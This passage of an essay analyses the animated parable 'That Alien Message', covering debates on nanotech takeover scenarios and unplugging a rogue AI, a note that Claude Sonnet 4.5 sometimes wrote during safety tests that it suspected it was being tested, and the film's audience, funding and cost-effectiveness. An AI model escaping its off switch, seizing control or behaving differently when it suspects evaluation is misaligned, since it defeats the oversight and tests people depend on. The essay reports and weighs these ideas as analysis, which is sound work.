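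Kokotajlo replied that the real question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed a roughly 50% chance of some very powerful self-copying factory at that tiny scale, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like material. He thought an AI could use people to do physical work without slowing to their pace, and that an automated lab might take a year or two. He admitted that he had made up the 50%, and said that as far as he could tell titotal's numbers were no better.

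After the same investigation was reposted on LessWrong as *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, readers argued about whether one failed example should weaken the larger claim. One compared it to a prediction that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. If an engineer shows that the boilers are fine and the forecaster then says the ship will hit a sandbar instead, you should trust the forecast a little less. Another replied that the forecaster had been predicting sabotage all along, and the boilers were just one way to do it. The first reader seems right, since people usually offer their best example first, but the adjustment needn't be large. titotal hadn't asked for a large one, and said the post was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

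This criticism is weaker against the film than against the diamond scenario. The film's machines start as proteins, and every living cell shows that proteins can be part of something that copies itself. titotal also thought DNA-based nanotechnology was the most promising kind. The film doesn't suggest that thinking speeds up chemistry, either. In the senders' time, making the proteins takes three days, after less than three hours for everything else, so about 96% of the takeover is spent waiting for the lab.

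It is hard to believe that the first batch works. The people have run their own simulations and read about the senders' experiments, but they have never done an experiment in that universe. Moriarty's team also had good theory and still failed with diamond. Each failed batch would delay the people by days in the senders' time and give someone in the lab another chance to ask what the order was for.

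### The off switch

Gyges's simpler reason not to worry about a rogue AI is that "you can just unplug the AI we have now". It depends on people around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance. Gyges would start to worry a little about an AI that could get its own power, parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks we are nowhere close to one.

This is a good argument about present systems, and it shows why the film needs its tiny machines. Without some way to keep the computer running, the people would gain nothing by getting rid of the senders. But the senders also have an off switch, and they never see a reason to use it. By the time they might have seen one, the machines exist. In the interview with Patel, Christiano goes further and argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it. He puts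 the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down.

### A model that suspects a test

The film's people know that the senders are watching and act accordingly. Something faintly similar has happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. During safety tests, it sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results are a poorer guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. The senders have the same problem, since they judge the people by what they see them do.

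But the people in the film keep their thoughts to themselves and have a plan. Sonnet 4.5 voiced its suspicion that it was being tested where testers could read it, and noticing a test is not evidence that a model has a plan.

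## Who watched the film and what is known of its effect

The viewers and critics quoted so far come mostly from two discussion sites, and the film's YouTube audience is probably many times larger. Its size is hard to estimate because the services that track YouTube channels publish totals for Rational Animations as a whole and no dated view count for this film. vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) gives 22.9 million views and 351,000 subscribers on 21 April 2025. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* gives 34.2 million views and 470,000 subscribers on 17 August 2026. These channel totals set only a very loose upper limit on the film's own audience.

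The channel's average views per video are not much help either, because a single clip of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, accounts for 5.5 million of the channel's views. The channel was created in 2011, ten years before the studio, and the clip probably dates from that time. The median is a better guide. According to OutlierKit, the clip has 22.6 times as many views as the channel's typical video, so a typical video has about 240,000.

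OutlierKit also mentions *That Alien Message* among the channel's "breakouts", its label for videos with at least 1.5 times the recent median views, or roughly 365,000. This is weak evidence that the film did better than most. The analysis is AI-generated and contradicts itself about short videos, with one passage stating that the channel has none and another that they bring in 27% of its views.

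Any count would also go out of date. The channel uploaded almost nothing in the month before vidIQ's April 2025 reading but still gained about 9,700 views a day, so people must have been watching its older videos.

OutlierKit describes the audience as 85% male, three-quarters under 35 and already immersed in AI safety and effective altruism. It infers this from titles, descriptions and the other channels these viewers watch, without access to YouTube's data. The details are unreliable, since the audience shares it gives for five countries add up to 101%, but the general picture is believable. If it is right, many viewers already knew the argument.

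### What viewers said

By July 2026, Frost's script had 144 points on LessWrong and 43 on the Effective Altruism Forum, while Yudkowsky's story had about 400 on LessWrong. Points come from readers' votes, and the story has had sixteen more years to collect them. They also measure what forum members thought of a post, and many of those members may have read it without watching the film.

The LessWrong comments were few and friendly. One viewer called the film "beautifully animated" and accessible to a wide audience, and another was reminded of *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's novel about contact with aliens. A third jokingly asked for more decimal places for the 1.005 seconds between flickers, to work out how many fingers the senders have. The joke follows the film's own method, since an interval that looks odd to us might be a round number to beings who count differently. The cryonic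 suspension caused the most confusion.

It is harder to find anyone who changed their mind. The viewer who guessed that the film was about AI risk added, "If so, yes, I'm terrified", which sounds more like someone who was already worried. Another viewer, who readily identified with the people in the simulation, imagined being the superintelligence and using its tiny machines to study the parent universe before trying to "refactor" it. That viewer seems to have come away more curious than alarmed. One small effect is that at least one person went from the channel to the 2008 story and left a comment there.

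### Who paid

Grants pay for nearly all of the studio's work. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $285,000 in 2021 and another of $1,000,000 in 2023. Its page gave the 2024 grant as €2,740,000, or about $2,980,355. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), from the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists half as much, €1,370,000 or about $1,495,355. It notes that the amount changed in January 2025, so the lower figure is the current one. This brings the total for the three years to $2,780,355.

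The 2024 grant was for two years of animation costs starting in February of that year, so it probably helped pay for *That Alien Message*, which came out in September.

The studio has since confirmed a larger total of $4,395,132 to Marcus Abramovitch, who was comparing the costs of AI safety channels. Open Philanthropy's share of that would be about 63%. Abramovitch had first estimated about $3.5 million by adding the public grants, $400,000 from the charitable fund of the now-bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, and an allowance for smaller donors.

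vidIQ estimates that the channel earns at most about $1,400 a month from advertising. At that rate, it would take about 260 years to earn back $4.4 million. OutlierKit's estimate is lower.

Nobody has published a budget for this film, but $100,000 is a reasonable guess. The $4.4 million divided by the 46 videos that vidIQ counted in April 2025 is about $96,000 per video, and *That Alien Message* is close to the channel's average length.

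Open Philanthropy made the 2021 grants under a call for outreach that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". By that standard, a hundred viewers who go on to work on such risks could matter more than a million who enjoy the story and forget it.

### Minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put a number on this kind of work in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does, mostly in global health. Their unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality and divide by cost:

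quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more money, talent or influence. Fidelity compares a video with the average one by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who has been explaining AI safety for about ten years. A video scores 0.5 if you would swap two minutes of it for one minute of his. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches the one the rater most wants to spread.

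For a million views of a twelve-minute film, with a third of it watched on average, the first three terms give

1,000,000 × 12 × 0.33 = 3,960,000 viewer-minutes,

or about seven and a half years of continuous watching. Abramovitch and Chen gave Rational Animations 4 for its audience. If the film also got 0.5 for fidelity, about the most that any channel except Miles's received, and a full 1 for alignment, the total would double to 7.92 million. At a cost of $100,000, that is 79 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Good AI safety channels manage 150 to 300, according to Abramovitch and Chen.

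A fidelity score of 0.5 may be too high for this film, because the score measures how well viewers take in the intended message and the script never mentions AI. Someone who values one minute of Miles as much as ten minutes of *That Alien Message* would score the film 0.1, which would lower the result to about 16 minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen also calculated the cost of buying people's attention directly. The table shows their figures beside the film's, before any adjustment for quality.

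| | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| The film, if it has a million views | about 40 |
| The film, if it has 240,000 views | about 10 |
| Paying people the world's average wage to watch | 10 |
| Advertising on YouTube | about 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 |

With only a typical number of views, then, the film would have done about as well as paying strangers to watch it. That comparison is a little unfair to the film, because the price of bought minutes leaves out the cost of making something to show. People who choose a video also probably watch more attentively than people who are paid to watch or can't skip it. And the film is still getting views, while its costs are in the past.

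### Eighth place

Rational Animations ranked eighth per dollar, although it had the most views of any channel in the comparison. Abramovitch attributed this to the studio spending "a boatload of money", more than all the others combined. One admirer, who shows the channel's videos to groups of friends, was "gobsmacked" by the total. The admirer would rather fund AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose first big video had cost about $126,000 and done extremely well. Chana Messinger, who works on that channel, warned that one hit is a poor basis for a forecast.

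Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and whose own channels were in the ranking, thought eighth place was surprisingly low for Rational Animations, which he considered the best-produced channel on the list. He objected especially to the audience scores, which were 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles. Abramovitch based the 12 on asking about 50 people, most of them at San Francisco gatherings, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Trazzi replied that people would remember Miles because he was the earliest and is one of the few who appear on camera. Abramovitch accepted that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but thought Miles's score should if anything be higher.

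Trazzi is right that the scores are subjective, and Abramovitch and Chen invited readers to substitute their own. But the scores don't explain the low rank, because Rational Animations is also eighth without any quality adjustment. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead of minutes, and Rational Animations came ninth, with about five.

Errors in the underlying data could matter more than the weights. Miles wrote that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million in the estimate, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He reckoned that it understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold. Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Rational Animations had confirmed its costs, but the 33% figure for how much of its videos people watch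 was still a guess, based on what other creators had said. Trazzi gets about 40% on a good twelve-minute video, so the guess is at least in the right range.

### Which minutes count

Dickens also suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. If so, counting every minute equally would make long videos look better than they are. Abramovitch countered that people rarely act on a one-minute clip, and that a book, which takes many hours, is more likely to move them.

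The last minutes of this film matter most. Someone who watches a third of its twelve minutes stops at about four minutes, when, by the chapter times in Summyt's *That Alien Message*, the people are still decoding the first grid. The senders don't appear until 8:13, and the talk of getting out begins at 9:43. Some viewers leave within seconds and others stay to the end, but 3.96 million minutes is only enough for 330,000 complete viewings, so at least 670,000 out of a million views would have been incomplete. Many of those viewers would have seen a puzzle about flickering stars and nothing about a takeover.

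### From watching to doing

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many cases of malaria the nets prevent. Trazzi developed a similar objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), arguing that if the aim is to get people to act, you should count how many do.

Trazzi's example was a video by a smaller channel, Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their political representatives using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations had also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views. From talking to people at both organisations, Trazzi believed it produced many fewer emails. Even 2,000 would have been only one for every 700 views. He attributed the difference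 to Siliconversations devoting the whole video to the request, instead of talking about AI risk in general and leaving a link in the comments.

Trazzi proposed multiplying a video's views by the share of viewers who do what it asks. Frost's script for *That Alien Message* doesn't ask for anything, so the film would score zero. That seems too harsh, and Trazzi saw the problem. A video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years, and he had needed several podcasts, articles and videos on one AI scenario before he felt he had absorbed it. A parable could easily be an early step, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of everything else the person saw.

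He also wanted to give extra credit for original work, because he thought a fifth video about the same idea changes fewer minds than the first. The originality of *That Alien Message* is hard to judge, because it retells a 2008 blog post that most of its YouTube viewers have presumably never read.

### Asking the viewers

Surveys can give more direct evidence of what people believe. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity's survival, reported its survey results in a comment under Abramovitch and Chen's estimate. The group surveys people who have seen news coverage or videos about AI and counts how many change their minds about whether it is an existential risk. On average, 22% made a lasting change, a large effect which suggests that media can shift opinion on this subject. But the group has worked mainly with traditional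 media, and an article that openly discusses the danger from AI leaves much less for the audience to work out than a parable does. People who have just read about extinction may also guess which answer the surveyors hope for.

Another commenter had built a video workshop called *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?*, in which participants answer a question at the start and again at the end about how important the AI revolution is. The share who put it on the level of the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%, according to the commenter, who acknowledged having a stake in the figures. The audiences included people at Cornell, Cambridge and the UK Cabinet Office. Unlike viewers of a film, participants also had to stop and answer questions along the way. It would be easy to ask viewers the same question before and after *That Alien Message*, along with another about what they thought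 the story was about.
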